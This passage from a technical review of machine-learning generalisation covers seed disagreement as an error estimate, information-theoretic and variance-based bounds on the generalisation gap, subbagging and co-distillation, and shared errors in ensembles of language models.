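Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the explanation is circular in practice. To know that disagreement estimates the error well, one must know that the ensemble of models trained with different seeds is calibrated on the data in question. Checking this requires labels, and with labels one could measure the test error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper. They consider it reasonable to assume calibration when the test data come from the training distribution.

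Kirsch and Gal also simplified the proof to a few lines. Expected disagreement is the error rate the networks would have if the true labels occurred in the same proportions as the networks' predictions, so the equality means only that this predicted error rate is correct on average. This makes the result much less mysterious, though it is still an empirical finding that networks come close to satisfying the equality.

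To test whether calibration is stable enough to assume, they trained 25 Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on its test set and on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source. Calibration worsened on both as they included inputs with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. So the guarantee is weakest for the inputs where a warning would be most useful. Yet test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between the two levelled off. The estimate therefore worked better than the theory would suggest, and the calibration errors do not explain why.

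Johnson and Zhang found clearer failures in experiments with iterate averaging, where disagreement was close to test error on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Earlier studies had used networks with almost no training error, whereas the average training error in these experiments was 0.4% on CIFAR-10, 4.7% on CIFAR-100 and 24.9% on ImageNet. Training on ImageNet normally stops before training error reaches zero, so the mismatch there arises under ordinary conditions. Disagreement also ranked procedures poorly by test error on ImageNet, with a Kendall correlation of only 0.25 for those with little final randomness.

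Disagreement and inconsistency can also move in opposite directions. As Johnson and Zhang trained ResNet-50 for longer on a tenth of ImageNet, inconsistency rose along with the generalisation gap, while disagreement fell with the test error until near the end. This happens because disagreement ignores confidence. If one network gives two labels probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the networks disagree, but their KL divergence is only 0.0008. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 for one network and 0.6 and 0.4 for the other, the networks agree on the label, but the divergence is 0.46. The two measures become similar for confident networks. On ImageNet, the correlation between disagreement and the generalisation gap was 0.47 over all networks and 0.80 after Johnson and Zhang excluded those with high training loss.

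### Language models

All these measurements date from 2021 to 2023, and most are on image classifiers that are small by current standards. Later work on language models has looked mainly at related questions. *PolyPythias* (2025) tracks accuracy and agreement between seeds across fifty pretraining runs of small language models and finds that pretraining is largely stable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) studies fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model is trained further on a particular task. It reports significant variation between seeds on two standard collections of language tasks, both in overall scores and in the answers to individual test questions.

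The source of the randomness seems to matter more for pretrained models than for the networks that Jiang and colleagues trained from scratch. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) uses agreement between fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model to predict accuracy on data from a different distribution. Across image and language tasks, the predictions were reliable only when the copies started with different random weights in their final layer, and not when the copies differed just in the order of the training examples or the subset they were trained on.

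Other studies compare different language models instead of different seeds. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how little probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. This measure detected wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did on tests of general knowledge, trivia and school mathematics. It flags doubtful answers, which is easier than estimating an error rate.

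Error rates are harder to estimate from disagreement because models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that on one large benchmark, when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often when the models are more accurate. For two models with equal error rates that repeat each other's wrong answers at this rate, disagreement equals the error rate only if 62.5% of each model's errors fall on questions the other also gets wrong. If the overlap is larger, disagreement underestimates the error rate.

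*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) gives an example of shared errors. Three language models classified students' difficulties in 100 items from mathematics tutoring dialogues. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.78 with each other, but only between 0.52 and 0.60 with the consensus of human raters. If the human consensus is taken as correct, estimating the models' error from their disagreement with each other would have made them look considerably more accurate than they were.

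## Variance of the algorithm's output distribution

Training twice on the same data with different seeds gives two draws from the same distribution over models. Changing the training set changes this distribution, and we can bound the expected generalisation gap by the size of that change. Here p(w|S) is the probability, or probability density, that the algorithm returns model w after training on S, and p(w) is the average of p(w|S) over training sets.

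### The mutual-information bound

The mutual information I in Johnson and Zhang's bound is the average KL divergence of p(w|S) from p(w). Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved their bound from I alone in this general form:

|E[gap]| ≤ σ√(2I/n).

Here σ limits the spread of a fixed model's loss on a random example. The tails of the loss must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Losses between 0 and 1 always satisfy this with σ = 1/2.

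The proof compares two situations. In the first, we measure the model's average loss on its own training set S. In the second, we measure it on an independent training set S′, where its expected value is the expected test risk because the model never saw S′. The expected gap is the difference between the two. The Donsker–Varadhan formula limits how much an expectation can differ between two distributions with a given KL divergence, and here it gives, for every λ,

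I ≥ λE[gap] − λ²σ²/(2n).

The best choice, λ = nE[gap]/σ², turns this into the bound.

### From covariance to variance

Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues derived a bound from the variance of p(w|S) instead. Let R(w) be the test risk of a fixed model w, and r_S(w) its average loss on S. The first step is a change of measure. Instead of averaging over the training sets that led to w, we average over all training sets and weight each by p(w|S):

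E[gap] = ∫ E_S[(R(w) − r_S(w)) p(w|S)] dw.

For a fixed w, the average of r_S(w) over training sets is R(w). We can therefore subtract the constant p(w) from the weight without changing the result:

E[gap] = ∫ E_S[(R(w) − r_S(w))(p(w|S) − p(w))] dw.

The integrand is now a covariance. It is positive if the algorithm tends to choose w on training sets where w performs better than it does on the data distribution, which is roughly what overfitting means.

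Hölder's inequality bounds the average of a product by a product of averages of powers. With both exponents equal to 2, it says that a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of r_S(w) is at most σ/√n, because r_S(w) is an average of n independent losses. Hence

|E[gap]| ≤ ∫ √(σ² Var_S[p(w|S)]/n) dw.

For a discrete set of models, the integral becomes a sum. The theorem makes the same assumption about tails as Xu and Raginsky, but the proof only requires the loss of each model to have variance at most σ². The formula uses the variance, over training sets, of the probability of choosing a model. A 2025 theorem by Michael Gastpar and colleagues instead uses the conditional variance of the test risk.

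The bound can be exact. In one of the paper's examples, the training set is a single number, which is 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. After a 1, the algorithm predicts 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. After a 0, it always predicts 0. The training risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the test risk is 0.464, so the gap is 0.224. The probabilities of predicting 1 and of predicting 0 each have a standard deviation of 0.28 across training sets. The loss of either prediction has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the bound is 0.4 × (0.28 + 0.28) = 0.224. The bound equals the gap because, with one binary example, the loss and the output probability are perfectly correlated. The mutual-information bound with σ = 1/2 is 0.314.

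### Many possible outputs

Xu and Raginsky's bound can be tighter when the algorithm has many possible outputs. Take a deterministic algorithm that returns one of k models, each for a fraction 1/k of training sets. For each model, p(w|S) is 1 with probability 1/k and otherwise 0, so its standard deviation is √(k − 1)/k. The k standard deviations sum to √(k − 1), which gives a bound of σ√((k − 1)/n). The mutual information is ln k, so Xu and Raginsky's bound is σ√(2 ln k/n), which is smaller when k ≥ 4.

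| Number of models k | Variance bound, in units of σ/√n | Mutual-information bound, same units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5.3 |

The variance bound is slightly better than the mutual information bound for two or three models and much worse for many. With n = 10,000 and a loss between 0 and 1, it is vacuous once k exceeds 40,000. The ratio p(w|S)/p(w) equals k on the training sets that lead to w. The bounds differ because mutual information averages the logarithm of this ratio, while the variance bound uses its root mean square, about √k.

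Other exponents in Hölder's inequality reduce the problem. Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues prove a bound for every α ≥ 1, with the dependence term

V_α = ∫ (E_S|p(w|S) − p(w)|^α)^(1/α) dw

and the exponent α/(α − 1) on the loss. V_α grows with α and the loss term shrinks. For k = 1,000, α of about 1.09 and the paper's constants give 6.8 in the units of the table. If α moves towards 1 at the right rate as k grows, the bound recovers the √(ln k) dependence, though with a worse constant. At α = 1 itself, the loss term becomes the largest deviation of r_S(w) from R(w) over all training sets, which need not shrink with n. Values of α above 2 are useful for losses with infinite variance. For example, α = 3 requires only a finite moment of order 1.5, but the loss term then shrinks like n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2).

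Adding parameters has a similar effect to adding models. If the parameters vary independently, their log density ratios add while the mean squares of the density ratios multiply, so the α = 2 term can grow exponentially with dimension. Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues tested this in Bayesian linear regression with 100 examples and up to 10 parameters. With one parameter, the α = 2 bound was competitive. As parameters were added, it became loose, and the best α for the bound with explicit constants fell from 1.3 to 1.15.

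Rescaling the parameters, or any other smooth and invertible change of coordinates, leaves V_α unchanged, because when the coordinates stretch, the densities fall by the same factor as the volume grows.

### Adaptive density stability

To use the variance bound, we need to know how p(w|S) varies between entirely different training sets. It is usually easier to analyse the replacement of one example. The Efron–Stein inequality connects the two. For any function f of n independent examples,

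Var f(S) ≤ ½ Σᵢ E[(f(S) − f(Sⁱ))²],

where Sⁱ has a fresh draw in place of example i. For the mean of n numbers with variance v, each term in the sum is 2v/n², and half the sum is v/n, exactly the variance of the mean. The two sides differ when the effect of one example depends on the others.

Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues combine this inequality with a condition they call adaptive density stability. It requires that

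|p(w|S) − p(w|S′)| ≤ γp(w)

for every model w and all training sets S and S′ that differ in one example. A model that the algorithm rarely returns may therefore change its probability only slightly. By the Efron–Stein inequality, the standard deviation of p(w|S) is then at most γ√(n/2) p(w). Since p(w) integrates to 1, the variance bound becomes

|E[gap]| ≤ σγ/√2.

The two factors of √n cancel, so the bound shrinks with n only if γ does. For losses between 0 and 1, the condition also implies uniform stability of γ/2, which alone bounds the expected gap. The variance argument therefore improves the result only by a factor of √2.

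The paper's main example is the Gibbs posterior, a random algorithm that returns w with probability proportional to π(w)e^(−βr_S(w)). Here π is a distribution fixed in advance. With β = 0 the algorithm ignores the data, and as β grows it concentrates on models with low training risk. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, one replacement changes r_S(w) by at most 1/n. This changes e^(−βr_S(w)) by a factor of at most e^(β/n), and the normalising constant by at most the same factor, so p(w|S) changes by a factor of at most e^(2β/n). Replacing all n examples one after another changes it by at most e^(2β), so p(w|S) ≤ e^(2β)p(w). Together these give

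γ = e^(2β)(e^(2β/n) − 1).

For fixed β, γ is of order 1/n, but the factor e^(2β) is a problem when β is large. The table compares the result with other bounds for n = 1,000.

| Bound on the expected gap | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive density stability | 0.0052 | 3.5 million |
| Mutual information, √(β/n) | 0.032 | 0.10 |
| Earlier bound quoted by Xu and Raginsky, β/(2n) | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
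| Variance bound without the factor e^(2β) | 0.0007 | 0.008 |

Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate grows exponentially with β. The variance bound is not to blame for this. The factor e^(2β) comes from comparing p(w|S) with the average p(w), which allows for the replacement of all n examples in the worst direction. One can instead compare p(w|Sⁱ) directly with p(w|S), since they differ by at most (e^(2β/n) − 1)p(w|S). The Efron–Stein inequality then gives

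Var_S[p(w|S)] ≤ c E_S[p(w|S)²], where c = (n/2)(e^(2β/n) − 1)².

The mean square on the right is the variance plus p(w)². If c is below 1, rearranging shows that the variance is at most c/(1 − c) times p(w)², which leads to the last row of the table. For large n this bound is about 0.7β/n, close to the earlier one.

For n = 1,000, this repair works only up to β of about 22, and useful values can be larger. For 1,000 models with equal weight under π, Xu and Raginsky's bound on the excess risk over the best model is ln(1,000)/β + β/(2n), which reaches its minimum of about 0.12 at β of about 118. At that β, the adaptive density stability certificate is around 10¹⁰¹. The calculation also applies only to exact draws from the Gibbs posterior, not to noisy gradient methods that approximate it in finitely many steps.

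### The supersample construction

Continuous data cause a different difficulty, because a single training example can contain infinite information. Suppose points are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, with positive labels above some unknown threshold. The algorithm estimates the threshold as the smallest positive training point. Its expected test risk is below 1/n, but the mutual information is infinite, as *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) shows for a similar example. The training set determines the output exactly, although every particular output below 1 had probability zero before we saw the training set. The variance bound also fails, because p(w|S) has no density.

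Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid this by changing what the model can reveal. Draw 2n examples and arrange them in n pairs. For each pair, flip a fair coin to choose which example goes into the training set. The other one, called a ghost, stays out. Someone who sees all 2n examples and the trained model then tries to guess the coin flips. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, measures how much the model reveals about them. There are only n flips, so it is at most n bits, or n ln 2 in natural units, however many parameters the model has. For losses between 0 and 1,

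|E[gap]| ≤ √(2·CMI/n).

Swapping an example with its ghost reverses the sign of the difference in their losses. For a model fixed in advance, this difference therefore averages to zero over the coin flips, so the expected gap can be nonzero only if the model depends on them.

In the threshold example, the model reveals which of the positive points among the 2n is the smallest that the coins selected. That point is the smallest of all the positive points with probability 1/2, the second smallest with probability 1/4, and so on, unless two of them belong to the same pair, which makes the selected point easier to predict. The CMI is therefore at most 2 bits, or 1.39 nats. For n = 1,000, the bound is 0.053. Steinke and Zakynthinou also prove that an algorithm with no training error has an expected test risk of at most 3·CMI/n, which is 0.0042 here, about four times the true value.

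The construction also covers sample compression. If an algorithm's output depends only on k examples that it selects from the training set, its CMI is at most k ln(2n).

Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues adapt their bounds to this setting by replacing the training set with the coin flips. The number of parameters no longer limits the bound directly, but the bound can still be vacuous. Harutyunyan (2023), in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, points out that with a deterministic algorithm each selection most likely produces different weights. The weights then determine every flip, so the CMI is n ln 2 and the bound is 1.18. For α = 2 the bound is much looser, because with 2ⁿ equally likely outputs the dependence term is √(2ⁿ − 1).

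### Information about fewer examples

One way to get smaller bounds is to measure what the model reveals about part of the training set. Harutyunyan proves that, for a random subset S_U of m training examples,

|E[gap]| ≤ E_U[σ√(2I(W; S_U)/m)],

where I(W; S_U) is the mutual information between the model W and the subset. With m = n this is Xu and Raginsky's bound. With m = 1 it is the bound of *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019), which uses the information about each example separately.

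Harutyunyan also proves that the bound never gets smaller as m grows, so m = 1 is the best choice. When examples are independent, the amounts of information the model contains about each one add up to at most the information it contains about the whole set. For example, a model that stores only whether two random bits are equal contains no information about either bit alone, but one bit of information about the pair. Taking the square root before averaging also helps, because an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average.

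If an algorithm outputs the mean of n numbers drawn independently from the same normal distribution, its output has infinite mutual information with the full sample, but only ½ ln(n/(n − 1)) with any one number. For n = 100 this is about 0.005 nats, which bounds the expected generalisation gap at about 0.05 for any loss between 0 and 1.

These single-example bounds apply only to the expected gap. Harutyunyan bounds the mean square of the gap using the information about the whole training set, which is again infinite for the mean. Other bounds use the information about one example given all the others. This is never smaller than the information about the example alone, but it can be easier to calculate. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) apply bounds of this type to noisy gradient methods. They also construct a problem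 where most bounds based on KL divergence fail but uniform stability still guarantees a small gap.

The same argument works for coin flips, and m = 1 is again the best choice. Harutyunyan then replaces the weights with the model's predictions on one pair, which removes irrelevant information. For example, a threshold algorithm could encode its entire training set in the last digits of its output, which would make every weight-based bound vacuous but hardly change a prediction. Using predictions also works when training is deterministic, because the flips for the other pairs make the predictions on this pair random. With two classes, there are four possible pairs of predictions and two coin outcomes, so one only has to estimate a table with eight entries. The resulting bound closely followed the gap even for a network with 3 million parameters, trained deterministically on 4,000 examples,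 whose gap was about 1%.

### Experiments with pairs of losses

Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues use the losses on each pair instead of the predictions. Let d be the loss on the second example minus the loss on the first. Let p₀(d) be its distribution when the first example is in the training set and p₁(d) when the second is. With a fair coin, α makes no difference, and the bound for one pair is

½ Σ |d| · |p₀(d) − p₁(d)|,

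summed over the possible values of d. They average this over all pairs.

For MNIST, they trained convolutional networks to distinguish 4s from 9s, with 75, 250, 1,000 or 4,000 training images. At each size they drew five sets of pairs and flipped the coins 30 times for each set, for 600 networks in all. For CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 images, with two sets of pairs at each size and 40 rounds of coin flips for each set, for 240 networks. They evaluated both the 0-1 loss and the cross-entropy loss capped at 1. The table gives the ratio of each estimated bound to the average difference in loss between ghosts and training examples.

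| Estimate | MNIST, 0-1 loss | MNIST, capped cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss difference, with 1 in place of \|d\| | 1.9–2.0 | 7.4–28.4 | 1.8–1.9 |
| The two losses treated separately | Close to 1 | 1.5–17.2 | Close to 1 |
| Pair of losses, and three versions with losses randomly rounded to 0 or 1 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |

For capped cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, the first two estimates were again well above the gap and the others were close to it. The pattern also held on MNIST with 5%, 10% or 15% of the labels flipped.

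The first row is high because replacing |d| with 1 treats every change as the largest possible. With the 0-1 loss, this roughly doubles the estimate if networks only ever misclassify one of the two examples in a pair. In that case, p₀ and p₁ differ as much at d = 0 as at the error, but the difference at d = 0 should add nothing to the estimate. With cross-entropy, even tiny changes in loss count as 1.

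The actual gap for a pair is ½ Σ d(p₀(d) − p₁(d)), the same sum without the absolute values. The two sums are equal whenever putting an example into the training set makes outcomes that favour it more likely and the opposite outcomes less likely. One expects training to have this effect, so ratios close to 1 are unsurprising and mainly confirm that there are few exceptions.

Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues call their results descriptive comparisons, not certificates. For each pair, they estimated p₀ and p₁ from only about 15 networks each on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10, and did not add a margin for sampling error. The estimates also require the labels of the ghost examples, and anyone who has those labels can measure the gap directly from a single trained network.

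## Does reducing variability improve generalisation?

Inconsistency and the generalisation gap rose and fell together in Johnson and Zhang's experiments, but a third factor, such as the length of training, could drive both. To find out whether variability itself matters, one has to lower it deliberately, for example by averaging many models or by training models to agree. Test error is the right measure of the result, because an algorithm that ignores its data has no variability and no gap but still predicts badly.

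### Averaging over subsets

Leo Breiman proposed bagging in 1996 as a way to stabilise any learning algorithm. A variant called subbagging works as follows:

1. Draw m of the n training examples at random, without replacement.
2. Train a model on them.
3. Repeat this for B subsets and average the B predictions.

Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved that this stabilises every algorithm whose predictions lie in a bounded range, say from 0 to 1. They call an algorithm (ε, δ)-stable if, for every training set and every test point, at most a fraction δ of the training examples would change the prediction by more than ε if one removed them. (So δ is a fraction of examples here, not a probability of failure.) Let p = m/n, and suppose that B is so large that the average effectively covers all subsets. Subbagging is then (ε, δ)-stable whenever

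δε² ≥ p/(4(n − 1)(1 − p)).

The theorem assumes nothing about the data distribution. The examples need not be independent, and an adversary may choose the test point.

With n = 500 and subsets of 250, the right-hand side is 1/1,996. For δ = 0.05 this gives ε = 0.10, so at any test point at most 25 of the 500 examples can move the prediction by more than 0.10. Subsets of 50 would lower ε to 0.033, and subsets of 450 would raise it to 0.30. Smaller subsets give more stability, but each model learns from less data. A finite B adds some noise, but about 875 subsets of 250 are enough to guarantee that at most 10% of the examples can move the prediction by more than 0.20, which is twice the δ and twice the ε.

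The proof uses the fact that removing example i leaves exactly the subsets that never contained it. The change in the average prediction therefore depends on how strongly a subset's prediction correlates with the presence of example i. Predictions between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, and the presence of one example in a subset is almost independent of the presence of another. Together, these facts limit the combined effect of the n examples, so only a few can have a large effect. The mean square of the n changes is at most p/(4(n − 1)(1 − p)), and Chebyshev's inequality then gives the condition above. Soloff and colleagues also constructed an algorithm for which the guarantee is tight to within a factor of about two in ε. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, a 2023 paper on prediction intervals, extends the result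 to the removal of several examples at once.

This kind of stability does not imply a lower test error. The memoriser, for example, outputs the right answer, 1, on its training inputs and 0 on all others. Let the loss be the distance from 1. After subbagging with p = 0.5, the memoriser outputs 0.5 on each training input, because half of the subsets contain that input, and still outputs 0 on new inputs. The training risk rises from 0 to 0.5 and the test risk stays at 1, so the gap halves although no prediction on new inputs has improved.

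The memoriser also shows why the theorem has to allow exceptions. Removing one training example changes the prediction at that example from p to 0, so subbagging cannot guarantee a worst-case change below p. For such algorithms, Soloff and colleagues recommend estimating test error with the leave-one-out error instead of the training error. The subbagged memoriser's leave-one-out error is 1, which matches its test error.

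For the mean of n numbers, subbagging has no effect, because the average of all the subset means is the full mean. It can help more with algorithms that react abruptly to their data, such as decision trees, in which a small change can switch an early branch. With squared loss, the risk of the averaged prediction equals the average risk of the individual models minus their average squared spread around the mean prediction, so it is never higher than their average risk. But the individual models are trained on only m examples and are usually worse than a model trained on all n, so the averaged prediction can be better or worse than that model's.

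The simulations by Soloff and colleagues measured stability, not accuracy. Logistic regression with 500 examples and 200 input variables was very unstable, but averaging models trained on 10,000 subsets of 250 examples (subbagging) made it stable enough to meet the guarantee. With 1,000 examples, logistic regression was already stable, and subbagging was about as stable, even though each model it averaged was highly unstable.

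### Choosing a model by vote

Training on subsets can also protect against rare but severe failures to generalise. In *Subsampled Ensemble Can Improve Generalization Tail Exponentially*, Qian, Ying and colleagues (2024) train a model on each of B random subsets of size k and return the most frequent model instead of averaging the models.

In the main example, the task is to choose θ between 0 and 1 to minimise the expected value of zθ, where z is symmetric around a mean of 1. The best choice is 0. The usual method minimises the average over the sample, so it picks θ = 1 whenever the sample mean is negative. A single very negative value can cause this mistake, and if z has heavy tails, the probability of making it may shrink only like a power of 1/n. With voting, the extreme value affects only the subsets that contain it, which are a fraction k/n of the total.

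The theorem for this method requires a finite number N of possible models. It also requires that, on k examples, the algorithm's most likely output has a higher probability than all the bad outputs together, where "bad" means an excess risk above some threshold t. The probability that the vote returns a bad model is then at most

N(4e^(−an/k) + e^(−bB)),

where a and b are positive and depend on those two probabilities. In the example, the condition holds for every k, because by symmetry a subset gives the right answer more than half the time.

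The exponential rate is easiest to see with disjoint subsets. If each of 20 subsets independently gives the right answer with probability 0.9, the chance that at least half are wrong is about 7 in a million. With 40 subsets it is about 2 in ten billion. The subsets in the theorem overlap, which makes the proof harder, but the rate still depends on n/k.

Neural networks have continuous parameters, so training would never produce the same model twice. Qian and colleagues therefore use half the data to train candidates and let subsets of the other half vote for every candidate whose loss is close to the lowest. The exponential bound still holds if average losses on subsets are reliable enough across the whole model class. The version without the split works better in practice, but they proved only that it converges, and only for a finite set of models. These bounds are on excess risk, so they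 concern performance on new data, but they don't guarantee good performance from an algorithm that usually fails when trained on k examples.

### Training two networks to agree

Averaging needs several models at prediction time. Co-distillation, which Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018), in *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation*, named and tested at scale, needs them only during training. In the version that Johnson and Zhang used, two networks a and b start from different random weights and see the training examples in different random orders. On each batch, network a minimises

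cross-entropy loss + β · average of KL(f_b(x)‖f_a(x)),

and b does the same with the roles reversed. They set β = 1. The penalty covers only the inputs used in training, so lower inconsistency on new inputs is a hope and not a certainty, just as with the loss itself.

Their first test used CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled and 41,000 unlabelled images. The base method, UDA, already trains a network to give the same prediction for differently altered copies of an image. Adding the agreement penalty lowered test error from 4.33% to 3.95%, averaged over five runs with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.12. The second test fine-tuned a pretrained EfficientNet-B4 on Food101 using SAM, a method that steers training towards flat regions of the loss. In this test, the penalty lowered test error from 6.00% to 5.77% over six networks, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.04.

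Both gains are small but well outside the run-to-run spread. The CIFAR-10 difference is about five times its standard error. The Food101 difference is more than seven times, even if the six co-distilled networks came in pairs from only three runs. Johnson and Zhang's baseline on Food101 was better than the 7.02% an earlier study had reached with SAM and a larger EfficientNet. They attribute this to basic settings such as the batch size and learning rate, which therefore mattered more than agreement did.

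The CIFAR-10 experiments used the same network, weight decay, learning-rate schedule and number of updates with and without the penalty. The batches were reduced so that each network used a similar number of unlabelled images. However, a confidence threshold for the penalty was tuned on 5,000 held-out labelled images. On Food101, SAM's own setting was chosen for the baseline and reused with the penalty.

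They also combined co-distillation with ensembles of two networks and with ordinary distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate an already trained teacher. All the networks below are ResNet-18s on Food101, and the teachers are ensembles of ResNet-18s. The spreads are standard deviations over four models.

| Method | Inconsistency | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One standard network | 0.30 | 17.09 ± 0.20 |
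| Average of two standard networks | 0.14 | 14.99 ± 0.05 |
| Average of two networks trained for agreement | 0.10 | 14.07 ± 0.08 |
| Student of a standard teacher | 0.19 | 15.74 ± 0.09 |
| Same, student trained for agreement | 0.14 | 14.99 ± 0.07 |
| Same, student and teacher trained for agreement | 0.10 | 14.41 ± 0.05 |

Test error and inconsistency fall together in both halves of the table. But when Johnson and Zhang replaced the standard ResNet-18 teacher with an ensemble of ResNet-50s, the student's error fell from 15.74% to 14.95%, while its inconsistency rose slightly, from 0.19 to 0.21. Distillation can therefore lower error by means other than reducing inconsistency.

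### Other explanations for the gains

Co-distillation trains two networks, so it takes about twice as much computation as training one. To check whether extra computation alone would help, Johnson and Zhang doubled the number of SAM updates on Food101 from 20,000 to 40,000, but this did not help. They report no such check for CIFAR-10. Sodhani, Delalleau and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training*, compared methods on ImageNet using equal computation, with 16 processors for one ResNet-50 or 8 for each of two. Co-distillation and standard training both reached about 76.1% accuracy.

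Regularisation is a second possible explanation. Sodhani and colleagues found that with the usual constant weight decay, co-distilled networks fitted the training data less well and had lower accuracy. They reached the standard accuracy only by reducing weight decay during training, which suggests that the agreement penalty also regularises the networks. A fair test would tune the regularisation separately with and without the penalty.

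The networks may also pass each other information. Anil and colleagues trained language models on a text collection so large that they used only 2.3% of it, so there was hardly any generalisation gap to reduce. Co-distillation still reached the baseline's best error in half as many steps. Most of this advantage disappeared when both copies had to train on the same part of the data. Two controls that only made the predictions less confident did not reproduce the gain.

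In another experiment, Anil and colleagues greatly reduced variability but barely improved accuracy. They trained models to predict clicks on advertisements and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed when they retrained. Co-distillation reduced the average change from 0.029 to 0.019, about 35%, but lowered the test loss only from 0.4480 to 0.4458, with spreads of 0.001 and 0.002 over five repetitions. More reproducible predictions are still useful to a company that retrains its model every week.

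So deliberate agreement can lower test error, but none of these experiments changes variability alone.

### Ensembles of larger models

Any test of averaging should compare the ensemble with one larger model of the same total size. In theory, the ensemble may have no advantage. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied regression on random features, where training adjusts only the final layer. They proved that, with more features than examples and no regularisation, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model. With slight regularisation, the predictions are approximately the same.

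Language models that learn their own features behave differently. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens (word pieces), repeating the data many times. They extrapolated that a single model with well-tuned weight decay would approach a held-out loss of 3.43 as its size grew without limit. An ensemble of 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their seeds would approach 3.34 as members were added, and three members were enough to get below 3.43. The estimated limits varied by at most 0.02 across three seeds, so this gap of 0.09 is probably real.

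The models that worked best in a large ensemble were not the best single models. More passes through the data and less weight decay let each member overfit more but lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27. This counts against always minimising the variability of individual models. The ensemble needs members that have learned different things, and averaging then removes much of the variation.

Distillation can also preserve most of the benefit in a single model. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models with a loss of 3.32 into one 300-million-parameter student with a loss of 3.36. The best ordinary model of that size had a loss of 3.57. In a further test, they continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 35.8% for one model and 40.6% for an ensemble of eight.

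### Errors that models share

Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between models. Suppose K models have errors with mean zero, equal variance s² and correlation r between each pair. The average of their predictions has a mean squared error of

s²(r + (1 − r)/K),

which never falls below rs², however many models one adds. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 forecasting questions. At that correlation, averaging three models removes about 15% of the squared error, and averaging infinitely many would remove 23%. For human forecasters, the paper gives typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, averaging three removes 53%.

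Agreement training has the same limit. When two networks make the same mistake with the same confidence, the penalty is zero, so the mistake isn't corrected. A language model that trains on its own consensus can even reinforce such mistakes. *UniSD*, a framework for training language models on their own outputs, uses agreement as a sign of reliability. In 2026 tests on science questions, 16.2% of the answers were wrong in the half with the least disagreement, compared with 36.5% in the tenth with the most. *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026) describes a method that also learns from the contrast with minority answers. On competition mathematics, this method avoided a late collapse in training and did better than methods that used only the positive signal from the consensus.

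How often pairs of models disagree does not determine whether a majority vote will help. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions of four equally common kinds. In the first case, a different pair of models fails on each of three kinds, and no model fails on the fourth. In the second, all three models fail on one kind, and a different single model fails on each of the others. In both cases, every model is wrong on half the questions and every pair disagrees on half. Yet the majority vote is wrong on 75% of questions in the first case and 25% in the second.

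*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses a related argument to show that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all models fail together. That rate caps the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' answers. Across 67 models from 21 providers, all were wrong on 17 of 330 problems from a mathematics benchmark, or 5.2%, so no such method could exceed 94.8% on those problems. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. The 5.2% estimate is uncertain because it rests on 17 problems, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

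Majority votes can score well below that cap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Doing better would require knowing which model to trust on each question. Chen tried four ways of predicting this for a pool of 15 models. The best scored 90.6%, against 90.1% for always using the best single model, a difference well within sampling error.

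## What can be certified from a finite data set

An algorithm's variability across the data distribution has to be estimated, because the distribution is unknown. A single trained model gives no information about this variability, since the model could have come from an algorithm that always returns it or from one that returns something different for every other training set. Without looking inside the algorithm, the only way to estimate its variability is to train it again on different data.

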